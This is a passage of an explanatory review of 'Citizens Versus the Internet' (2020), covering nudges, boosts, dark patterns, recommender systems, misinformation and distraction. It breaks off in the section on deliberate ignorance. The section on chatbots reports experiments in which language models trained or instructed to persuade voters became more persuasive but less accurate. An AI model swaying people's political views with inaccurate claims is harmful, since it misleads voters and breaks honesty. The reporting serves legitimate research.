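# "Citizens Versus the Internet" (2020): a review of online manipulation and the cognitive tools against it

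## What the review is and what it argues

*Citizens Versus the Internet*, by Anastasia Kozyreva, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig, reviews how websites, apps and social media platforms influence their users and how psychology can help those users protect themselves. It appeared on 16 December 2020 in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* (volume 21, issue 3, pages 103–156), a journal of the Association for Psychological Science. Kozyreva and Hertwig wrote it at the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, while Lewandowsky held posts at the University of Bristol and the University of Western Australia.

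"Citizens Versus the Internet" contains no new experiment. It gathers existing studies into what it calls a conceptual map, sorting the problems that people meet online into four groups and proposing four kinds of mental tool for dealing with them. It identifies law and ethics, technology, education, and the behavioural sciences as four places where a society can intervene, and deals mostly with the last. Two of its authors helped develop approaches it discusses. In 2017, Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff set out the theory of "boosting", the approach the review favours, and Lewandowsky, Ullrich Ecker and John Cook proposed "technocognition", one of the two alternatives.

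### How online settings differ from offline ones

Kozyreva and colleagues begin with eleven differences between online and offline life. Five concern how the settings work (the size of audiences, for instance, or the unlimited room for storing information) and six concern how people see them and behave in them. They concede that the border is blurring, since a driver following a navigation app is online and offline at once. Some things are also much the same in both settings. People on social networks, for example, have between 100 and 200 friends on average, with inner circles of about five and 15, much as they do offline.

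People can redesign online environments faster than physical ones, and this difference matters most for the rest of the argument. A platform can change a default setting, or add a step before users share a post, in less than a day, while a city may need years to build bike lanes. Both public-spirited designers and companies with something to sell can use that speed.

Small changes can also add up. In a large experiment published by Bond and colleagues in 2012, Facebook showed some users an "I voted" button with the faces of friends who had already clicked it. These users were 2.08% more likely to click the button than users who saw no such social information, and 0.39% more likely to vote in the real election than people who saw a purely informational message or none at all. Kozyreva and colleagues include the voting result because, although the effect on any one person is tiny, a platform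 can make the same change for millions of people at once, and a few votes can decide an election.

Online contact also distorts people's sense of what others believe. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat would struggle to find neighbours who agree, but can easily find people who do among Facebook's billions of users. When a scattered minority gathers in one place online, its members can overestimate how many people share their view.

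### Choice architecture and nudges

Choice architecture is the design of the setting in which people choose. Examples include the order of dishes in a cafeteria, the ranking of restaurants on an online map, and the privacy settings on a new account. Unlike some offline choices, every online choice happens in a setting that somebody planned, because somebody had to build the page.

A nudge is a change in choice architecture, the way options are presented, that steers behaviour predictably without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the term famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge but banning junk food does not. The best-known kind is the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. People tend to stay with a default because they read it as a recommendation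 or because switching feels like giving up something they already have.

Kozyreva and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which found that defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which expresses how widely individuals vary. If the outcome follows a bell curve, a d of 0.68 puts the average person in the group given the default above about 75% of the other group. For a yes-or-no choice, a common conversion makes this roughly equal to raising uptake from 50% to 77%, a large increase for a change that costs almost nothing.

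Later work found much weaker evidence for nudges in general. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, but studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of this bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. For nudging overall, the data fitted an average effect and no average effect about equally well, so the analysis left the question open, although the title is easily misread as saying that nudges don't work. For nudges that only give people information, the average fell to zero, with strong evidence against any effect.

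Defaults belong to a third group, nudges that change the structure of the choice. For this group, Maier and colleagues cut the estimated effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and also found an average near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a serious objection to both reanalyses. The corrected models still imply large differences between nudges, and they reach zero partly by assuming that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, that assumption implies that a great many backfiring nudges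 went unpublished. That may be so, but the true effects might instead be mostly small and positive with a few large ones, and the data are not enough to tell which. Replication Index therefore averages only the positive half of the modelled effects and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence for nudging than it seems, because the upper half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and a policy maker does not know in advance which half a new nudge will fall in. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that the pooled studies are too different from one another for either the original or the corrected average to mean much.

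Evidence from outside the journals avoids some of this trouble. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two American nudge units, which run such trials for governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, their 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. So the effects were real, but about a sixth of the size reported in the journals. DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, however, so their result does not bear directly on the 0.68.

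Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, state that research on defaults shows no sign of publication bias, but they rely on the same 2019 meta-analysis that produced the 0.68. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an effect of 0.58 for defaults, from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Hu and colleagues (2025), whose results *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises, pooled fourteen earlier meta-analyses and found an effect of 0.40 for nudges that change the structure of a choice. Their overall average of 0.27 fell to almost nothing after one correction for the inflated results of small studies, though that correction can overshoot. Defaults probably work, and better than most nudges, but 0.68 looks too high as a forecast for the next one.

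Kozyreva and colleagues were fairly cautious about how well nudges work. They noted that making organ donation the default seems to achieve little when families can object, and they warned that any behavioural intervention may have small effects. But their main worry about nudges is who does the nudging. A company can also use defaults to sign people up for a subscription or to collect their data. Even a well-meant default substitutes the designer's judgement for the user's, though the user can overrule it.

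### Technocognition and boosts

Technocognition means changing online platforms on the basis of findings about human thinking, often by adding a little friction. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, troubled by toxic comments, made readers pass a short comprehension quiz on an article before they could comment on it. Anyone who passed could write whatever they liked. NRK hoped that the quiz would make people think first and put off trolls. Kozyreva and colleagues distinguish this from a nudge because the quiz blocks commenting until the reader answers correctly. They give no figures on whether the comments improved. They want public oversight of such designs because authoritarian governments use friction too, to keep citizens away from information.

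A boost is an intervention that builds a person's own competence to decide, and it needs that person's knowing cooperation. The review's example comes from medicine. An advertisement might announce that a drug reduces the chance of stroke by 48%, which sounds impressive. Without the drug, 28 people per 1,000 have a stroke, and with it, 15 do. That is an absolute drop of 1.3 percentage points, so about 77 people would have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke. (The printed counts give a relative drop of 46%, but rounding could explain the difference.) Both descriptions are correct, but a patient needs the second to judge how much the drug is likely to help.

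The boost is a rule that patients can learn, which is to always ask for health statistics in absolute numbers. The rule also works for the next drug, and nobody has to redesign the advertisement. A patient who finds it useless can ignore it. By contrast, people may never notice that a default has influenced them, and its effect usually ends when the designer removes it.

Statistics on boosts need the same scepticism as statistics on nudges. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Hertwig, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts in health, finance and sustainability. The average effect was 0.173, which fell to 0.063 after adjustment for publication bias. These figures pool the three approaches, so they don't show which works best, but they give no reason to think that publication bias spares research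 on boosts.

### Two views of human reasoning

Nudging and boosting rest on two readings of the same psychology. From the 1970s onwards, Daniel Kahneman and others documented systematic errors in how people judge risks and probabilities, and traced them to heuristics, the rules of thumb people use in place of full calculation. Thaler and Sunstein built the case for nudging on this work. If people's errors are predictable and hard to train away, and their willpower is weak, it makes sense to change their surroundings rather than how they think.

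Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff start from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people with limited time, knowledge and computing power look for an answer that is good enough. On this view, people are limited but able to learn, and a rule of thumb can do very well in the right environment. Herzog and Hertwig cite studies from business, health care and law in which simple rules predicted at least as accurately as complex models when information was scarce. They also suspect that research methods partly explain the gloomier view of human reasoning. Experimenters in the 1950s and 1960s often let people practise and gave them feedback, and concluded that people were decent intuitive statisticians. Later experimenters mostly gave people written puzzles just once, without feedback.

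One example in the review shows how changing the format of a problem can make it easier. At a clinic, 10% of patients have sepsis, 80% of those with sepsis show certain symptoms, and so do 10% of those without it. It is hard to work out from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. It is easier with counts. Out of 100 patients, ten have sepsis, and eight of these show the symptoms. Of the other 90, nine show them too. That makes 17 patients with symptoms, eight of whom have sepsis, or about 47%. People can learn to make this translation themselves, and the case for boosting rests on findings of this kind. The example is a weaker guide to the internet, where nobody is trying to help the reader and the format of the problem keeps changing.

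Hertwig's side has sharpened the contrast between nudging and boosting over time. *Moving from nudging to boosting*, a 2025 paper with Hertwig as corresponding author, describes nudging as a "deficit model" of human thinking. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises research finding that nudges work about equally well on people who decide automatically and people who deliberate, and that telling people about the nudge makes no difference. Whether they already wanted the option does matter. If this holds up, a nudge need not exploit a defect in thinking, and the complaint that nudges depend on concealment is much weaker.

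### Why the authors prefer boosts

Kozyreva and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on boosts:

1. The philosophy of the internet, as they see it, is one of empowerment, and European digital policy has adopted the same goal.
2. Calls to improve people's digital skills were growing louder, yet nobody had drawn up a systematic account of what psychology could contribute.
3. Commercial designers control most online settings, and public-spirited ones have far less power and money.
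4. Boosts are probably the least paternalistic tools available to policy makers, and potentially the most durable, because a general skill can outlast the platform on which someone learned it.

The first is a statement of values and the second a reason for writing the article. The third matters most to the case for boosts. A government that wants to nudge people on a social network needs the network's cooperation or a law to compel it, but it can teach people a skill without either. The fourth reason requires the skill to last and carry over to new situations, which is an empirical question that has to be settled tool by tool. Boosts also take effort, and Kozyreva and colleagues accept that some people will be unable or unwilling to make it. They want boosts, at the very least, to complement regulation and nudges.

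The four challenges on their map are:

- persuasive and manipulative choice architectures, which push users towards choices that serve a company
- AI-assisted information architectures, the authors' term for algorithms that filter and rank what people see
- false and misleading information
- distracting environments

The four tools are:

- self-nudging, or redesigning one's own digital surroundings
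- deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use some of the information on offer
- simple decision aids for judging what one reads
- inoculation, which shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique before they meet the real thing

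## Four ways online settings work against their users

### Manipulative choice architecture

Kozyreva and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion appeals to people openly. Coercion removes every option but one, as when a service tells users to accept its privacy terms or delete their accounts. Manipulation leaves the options in place but covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Much commercial design is borderline manipulative. For example, red notification badges suggest urgency, and an endless feed gives users no natural place to stop.

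Dark patterns are interface designs that steer, pressure or deceive users into choices they did not intend. One type is the "roach motel", which is easy to get into and hard to get out of. When the review appeared, opening an Amazon account took a few clicks, but closing one required finding a hidden option and then writing to customer service. This example fits the review's definition of manipulation awkwardly, because the design works by wearing people down, and someone searching for a cancel button knows what is going on.

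Hidden defaults fit the definition more closely. Most people never click several levels into a settings menu, so they may not realise that they are, for example, sharing their location. A company can also make the more private option sound dangerous. Facebook warned users that if face recognition was off, it could not use the technology to catch a stranger using their photo to impersonate them.

The review relies on *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) for the prevalence of dark patterns. The researchers used software to visit about 11,000 popular shopping sites, put products in the basket and go on to the checkout, collecting text from the pages. They then sorted the text into clusters and inspected them. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sites visited. The patterns on 183 sites were outright deceptive. They also found 22 outside companies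 that supplied ready-made dark patterns. The count of dark patterns is a lower bound because software that reads only text misses tricks of colour and layout.

Newer counts are much higher. The FTC (2024), the American consumer protection agency, reported that officials from 26 countries examined 642 sites and apps selling subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of them. A European check of 399 online shops, described in Osborne Clarke's *European consumer protection watchdogs publish 'dark patterns' statistics*, found them on 148, or 37%. An EU study quoted on the website Deceptive Patterns found them on 97% of the most popular sites and apps. These counts used different methods and samples, so they don't show a rise from 11% to 97% in a few years. People notice more than a text crawler does, subscription services have more to gain from obstructing cancellation,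 and a broader list of patterns will match more sites.

Dark patterns also work. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) summarises experiments in which Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a dubious service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Less educated people were especially susceptible to the mild versions.

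Consent pop-ups, the boxes that ask visitors to accept tracking, can steer users toward accepting even where the law forbids hidden defaults. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires consent to be freely given. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 pop-ups on popular British sites. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: users had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no box could be ticked in advance. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the result agrees with what psychologists know about defaults and effort.

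Compliance appears to have improved since. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of websites from 30 European countries. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. This test was easier to pass than the one behind the 11.8% figure, because a reject button counted even if it was several clicks away.

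Sites with a reject button can also make refusing hard. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, surveyed 14,000 sites in 2025 and reported that refusing was harder than accepting in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the region. Some sites charged users to refuse, and others kept setting third-party cookies after users refused. The American figure comes from only 84 banners, so the regional differences mean little. The overall pattern supports the review's account. Companies have dropped some of the crudest designs, but protecting privacy still takes users extra effort.

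### AI-assisted information architecture

The second challenge comes from systems that filter and rank information, such as search engines, news feeds, video recommendations and targeted advertising. Nobody could use the internet without some filtering, and it can help users find what they want. Someone in Sydney who searches for "Newcastle" probably wants the city 200 kilometres up the coast. Kozyreva and colleagues don't regard such systems as harmful in themselves, but they object that users cannot find out why one item ranks above another. Companies treat their ranking methods as trade secrets, and even the engineers who build machine-learning systems can find them hard to interpret.

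#### Recommendations and radicalisation

YouTube is the review's main example. The main aim of its recommendation system was to increase viewing time. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci reported in 2018 that YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist material after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and left-wing conspiracy theories after she watched videos of Bernie Sanders. An investigation by *The Guardian* with Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, also found that the system favoured divisive and sensational videos. Kozyreva and colleagues concluded that the system tended to radicalise viewers step by step.

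This evidence covered what YouTube recommended, but could not show how many people watched those videos or whether those who did were already looking for them. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, the period that had caused the alarm. Far-right videos had a small and stable audience, whose members tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations were systematically driving people to far-right videos.

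Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 Americans in 2020, after YouTube changed its recommendation system. Extremist channels drew most of their views from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who did not subscribe. In a 2024 experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts copy real people's viewing and then follow only the recommendations. On average, the videos these accounts watched from that point were less partisan than those the real users chose.

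An audit by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) was less reassuring. They trained 100,000 artificial accounts on political videos and found that recommendations from problematic channels grew more common as an account watched more, especially for accounts far to the right. These recommendations never made up more than 2.5% of the total, but over a third of the accounts were shown at least one. Artificial accounts that click on whatever comes next are a poor model of people, so studies of real viewers deserve more weight. The step-by-step story seems wrong for the typical viewer, but it may still be true of a few, whom an average over thousands of users would hardly reveal.

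Ranked news feeds can evidently influence political opinions, but the effect depends on the platform and is often very small. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, and found no significant change in polarisation. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. Moving users from a chronological to a ranked feed shifted them towards conservative positions on some issues, while moving users the other way had no comparable effect.

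#### Search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) gave undecided voters a simulated search engine whose results favoured one candidate. According to the review, such rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This figure is relative, so if 50 out of 100 people backed a candidate before searching, a 20% shift would bring the number to 60. Most participants in the early experiments were Americans reading about an Australian election they knew almost nothing about. Among Indian voters during a real campaign, the shift was about half as large.

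The experiments show that order matters, because people click on the top results and trust them. They do not show whether any real search engine favours a candidate. Robertson and colleagues (2023) later recorded what Google showed people and what they clicked on, and found that users chose news that was more partisan than what Google showed them. Kozyreva and colleagues compare the 20% figure with the narrow margins of recent American elections. That comparison holds only if a search engine is biased and the voters have no other source of information.

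#### Targeted political advertising

Microtargeting means using personal data to show different messages to different people. The review reports that a computer with access to 300 of a person's Facebook likes can judge their personality better than their spouse can. It also cites a former employee's account of how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, aimed frightening messages at anxious people during Trump's 2016 campaign. But the review had little evidence on whether such targeting changes votes.

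Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting with political advertisements about policy. They measured which advertisements worked best on which people, then compared a targeted campaign with an untargeted one. In one study targeting did better by 70% or more, though mostly on one of the two issues. Using several personal characteristics worked no better than using just one, which weighs against the idea that detailed psychological profiles give campaigns a powerful advantage. In 2024, Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the review, found that advertisements matched to personality were somewhat more persuasive than mismatched ones. Their participants read the messages in a survey, not in a feed where they could scroll past them. The review was right that targeting can help a campaign, but nobody has shown that it decided the Brexit referendum or the 2016 US election.

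#### Persuasion by chatbots

The review appeared two years before ChatGPT, and the AI it describes selects messages that people have written. A chatbot writes its own messages and can answer objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

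Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before real elections. Americans leaning towards Trump who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of a campaign video. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around ten points. These effects are larger than those in most research on targeted advertising, although participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, which few voters would choose to do. The findings support the review's concern about machines influencing political opinion more than its explanation, which relied mainly on psychological profiles.

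### False and misleading information

Kozyreva and colleagues use "disinformation" for false or misleading content that people spread with malicious intent, and "misinformation" where the intent is unknown or does not matter. They use "false news" for inaccurate information presented as news. Much of the dispute about how serious the problem is comes from researchers counting different categories.

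#### How much people see

The review compares five American studies, all of which found that few people see much false news. The main results of four of them are:

| Study | What the researchers tracked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues (2020) | television and online use, 2016–2018 | false news made up 0.15% of the daily media diet |
| Grinberg and colleagues (2019) | Twitter feeds of 16,442 registered voters, late 2016 | 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures |
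| Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) | web browsing of 2,525 people, October–November 2016 | 44.3% visited an untrustworthy site; such sites supplied 5.9% of news articles |
| Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) | Facebook sharing by 1,191 people around the 2016 election | over 90% shared nothing from false-news sites |

The figures of 0.15% and 5.9% are shares of different totals, so they don't conflict. Allen and colleagues' 0.15% is a share of everything people watched and read, most of which was entertainment. They estimated that news made up about 14% of that total, so false news was roughly 1% of news. Across the studies, older people and conservatives saw or shared more false news than others did.

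Kozyreva and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound. Every study counted visits to, or links from, a fixed list of websites, and the shortest list had 21 names. The lists left out false advertisements, politicians' unchecked statements and misleading stories in mainstream media. Before the British election of December 2019, for example, fact-checkers judged 88% of a sample of the Conservative party's Facebook advertisements misleading, against about 7% of Labour's. Kozyreva and colleagues add that counting clicks misses people who see only a headline, since Facebook users follow just 7% of the news links in their feeds. This second point applies to only some of the studies, because Grinberg and colleagues counted what appeared in people's feeds and Allen and colleagues estimated it.

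Later research on vaccines strengthens the first point. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) examined links about vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 0.3% of the views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines, many of them from mainstream outlets, were each less persuasive but reached far more people. The researchers estimated that these stories did 46 times as much as the flagged links to lower people's willingness to be vaccinated. One widely read newspaper report, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, was accurate, but its headline suggested that the vaccine had caused the death, which nobody had established.

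The opposing view has also gained support. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate exaggerates how much false content the average person sees and how far social media is to blame for broader problems such as polarisation. In their view, the danger lies in a small fringe of people who actively look for such material. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied the same year, in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, that researchers have good evidence that misinformation can do serious harm.

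Both sides can cite the same numbers because average exposure is a poor measure of harm. Rumours about child kidnappers in Indian WhatsApp groups in 2018 incited at least 16 mob attacks, in which 29 people died, yet such rumours would make up a tiny share of the media a nation consumes. But some of the review's figures exaggerate the problem. It reports that the 20 most popular false election stories of 2016 drew 8.7 million reactions, shares and comments on Facebook, against 7.4 million for the top 20 from real news sites. Real news outlets published far more than 20 stories, so the two top-20 lists are weak evidence of what most users saw.

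#### Why false news spreads

The review names three psychological causes. People attend more to negative and emotional material than to neutral material, and they are drawn to anything new. Social media also reward quick reactions, so users seldom stop to ask whether a story is true.

The evidence on emotion and novelty comes largely from Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018), who traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter. False stories spread faster and further than true ones, differed more from what users had recently seen, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The study covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so the result may not hold for ordinary news. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that users were more likely to pass on false stories, but that true and false cascades of equal size had nearly the same shape.

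Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones flattered their own party. In one experiment that the review cites, however, people were only slightly more willing to share true headlines than false ones, but much more willing to share headlines that suited their politics. People can share a story they know is doubtful, or share it without thinking about whether it is true.

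Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, tested whether the emotional language that may make falsehoods attractive also makes them more convincing. In the study, 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change, some of which used one of seven techniques, including loaded language, name-calling and appeals to authority. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly because people became less willing to accept true statements. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false claims. But appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy, which presents an issue as having only two possible positions, helped false claims relative to true ones.

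These results cast doubt on the idea that emotional language reliably makes people believe something. They have little bearing on the review's account of how content spreads, since participants had to read every statement and did not choose what to look at or share. An insult may still attract the attention of thousands of people, even if it convinces few of them. The findings also suggest that defending accurate science in heated language may not make it more convincing.

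#### Manufactured reality

Kozyreva and colleagues end with "the death of reality", a scenario from a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In it, Michael Mazarr and colleagues imagined that by 2023 it would be common to manufacture a convincing reality from scratch. They were roughly right about the technology, since by then anyone could generate realistic pictures or clone a voice with cheap public tools. The scenario also had people losing any shared sense of what is real. That is much harder to measure, and there is no sign in the exposure studies above that it had happened by 2023.

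### Distracting environments

The fourth challenge concerns attention. Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention, and the review argues that companies now compete for this scarce attention. One sign is that topics fade faster, with a popular Twitter hashtag lasting 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. These figures measure collective attention, so individuals could still concentrate as well as ever while public conversation moved faster.

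#### Why people keep checking

To explain why people keep returning to their phones, Kozyreva and colleagues turn to B. F. Skinner's experiments with rats and pigeons. Skinner gave an animal food for pressing a lever and varied the rule, or schedule, that decided when the food came:

- fixed ratio: a reward after a set number of presses
- variable ratio: a reward after a number of presses that varies around an average
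- fixed interval: a reward for the first press after a set time
- variable interval: a reward for the first press after an unpredictable time

When rewards come at fixed times, an animal learns to pause after each one, because pressing the lever again right away does nothing. Unpredictable rewards remove the reason to pause, since the next press might bring a reward. They also make it hard to notice when the rewards have stopped, so the animal keeps pressing for longer. Variable-ratio schedules produce the highest response rates, while variable-interval schedules produce steady, moderate ones.

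Writers often compare social media to slot machines, which reward players after an unpredictable number of tries (a variable-ratio schedule). The comparison fits scrolling through a feed, where every swipe is another try, better than it fits checking messages. Messages arrive at unpredictable times whether or not anyone looks, so checking twice as often does not bring twice as many. This is a variable-interval schedule, which predicts steady rather than frantic checking.

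A co-founder of the dating app Tinder has acknowledged that behaviourist research inspired its design. For most other companies, the review can only suggest such an influence. There is better evidence that users respond to social rewards. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that a model of reward learning, originally developed for animals, predicted when people would post again. People posted sooner when they received likes at a higher rate. This does not prove addiction, because learning from rewards is ordinary behaviour.

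#### What distraction does to performance

"Citizens Versus the Internet" reports that notifications disrupt demanding tasks even when people do not pick up the phone, and that a phone's mere presence can reduce mental performance. The second claim comes from Adrian Ward and colleagues (2017), who had students leave their silenced phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. Those with the phone in another room did best on tests of working memory and reasoning. The researchers suggested that resisting the urge to check the phone uses up some of a person's attention.

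The finding has not replicated well. Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda (2022) repeated the study and found that the phone's location had no effect. In meta-analyses, Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023) found a small negative effect, but Hartanto and colleagues (2024) found no reliable effect. Any harm from a silent phone on the desk is probably slight.

The review's claim that heavy media multitaskers find it harder to ignore irrelevant things has similar problems. Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein had already reported in 2017 that the association was small and disappeared after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Even a reliable association would not show that multitasking damages attention, since easily distracted people may multitask more.

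The evidence against constant connection is stronger when the phone is in use. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 467 people agreed to block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks, while keeping calls and text messages. Their mood and their ability to sustain attention improved, although many did not keep the block in place for the full two weeks. The participants knew what the experiment was about, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement, particularly in mood.

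## Four cognitive tools and how well they work

Kozyreva and colleagues match each tool to a kind of problem. They advise people to counter designs that exploit habits by changing their own surroundings or staying away from some sources, since nobody can notice and resist every attempt at influence. For false information and targeted persuasion, they recommend getting better at judging what one sees. They acknowledged in 2020 that researchers had tested only some of the tools directly, and that the case for the others rested on related work about nudges, self-control and rules of thumb.

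### Self-nudging

To self-nudge, a person picks a goal, finds the cue or default that works against it, and changes that. Someone who eats too many biscuits can put them on a high shelf, and someone who opens Instagram too often can take it off the home screen.

The review describes three kinds of self-nudging. The first changes how easy a temptation is to reach, for example by turning off all notifications except those from real people, or by using social media only on a home computer. The second changes default settings, such as those for privacy and personalised advertising. The third uses software, such as an app that blocks notifications for an afternoon or a browser add-on that tracks whether someone's reading is as balanced as they want.

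#### Batching notifications

If a phone delivers all its alerts at 9am, 3pm and 9pm instead of as messages come in, a glance at 11am shows nothing new, and the first glance after 3pm shows everything at once. This turns a variable-interval schedule into a fixed-interval one, which according to the review produces the least checking. The conversion is only partial, because anyone who opens an app can still read messages as they arrive.

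Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested this schedule on 237 smartphone owners in India. For two weeks, participants received their alerts as usual, every hour, three times a day, or never. Those who got them three times a day reported better moods, better concentration and more control over their phones than those who got them as usual. Receiving no alerts brought few of these benefits and made people more anxious about missing something. Participants reported all these results themselves and knew which schedule they were on. Nearly a third of those who started completed too few surveys to be counted.

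A later randomised trial with 205 participants tested switching notifications off for a week. It made no difference to how often participants checked their phones or how long they used them, though checking felt less like a habit. Alerts may therefore drive checking less than the comparison with Skinner's pigeons suggests.

#### Apps that interrupt

The app one sec interrupts users when they try to open an app they have chosen to limit. It shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds and then lets them continue or cancel. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users backed out after 36% of these interruptions. By the end, they also tried to open the target apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, the two changes cut actual openings by 57%.

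The field study had no comparison group without the app, so it cannot show how much of the drop one sec caused. People tend to install such an app when they are most fed up with their habits, and some would have cut down anyway. A separate online experiment, in which 500 people chose whether to watch short videos, is better evidence on why the app works. The option to back out helped most, the delay helped somewhat, and the message had no effect.

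Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, examined logs from 1,039 existing users, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Attempts to open the target apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off, but the share of attempts that users abandoned fell too. The researchers think the remaining openings were more deliberate. Some users described them that way, but another had got used to the wait. The logs also leave out everyone who had given up on the app before the researchers recruited participants. The app's developer, Frederik Riedel, co-wrote both papers.

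*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar app, Wellspent, which reminds users when they pass a limit they have set themselves. Among 70 iPhone users, those with the app spent about 29 minutes a day less on their most problematic social media app. The trial's main outcome, a questionnaire on problematic social media use, showed no significant improvement, and an earlier paper from the same project found no overall effect on well-being or stress. The trial fell well short of its target of 108 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Software of this kind probably reduces the time people spend on the apps they choose to limit, at least for a few weeks, but it is much less clear whether they feel better as a result.

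#### The control paradox

Self-nudging can backfire for privacy. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein (2013) found that people disclose more when they feel in control of their information, even if the real risk is no lower. In one experiment, students answered fewer questions about themselves when told the researchers would publish a random half of the profiles than when told they would publish all of them. Random selection halved the chance that strangers would see the answers, but it took away the feeling of control.

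Facebook users can similarly decide which friends see a post but have little say over what the company does with the information. Kozyreva and colleagues therefore want the law to protect personal data whatever settings users choose. They add that most people have never learned how nudges work.

### Deliberate ignorance

Deliberate ignorance may be the better choice when people can't disregard information once they have seen it. It looks irrational on the standard theory of choice, which assumes that people can always give free information no weight, so having it can never make a decision worse.

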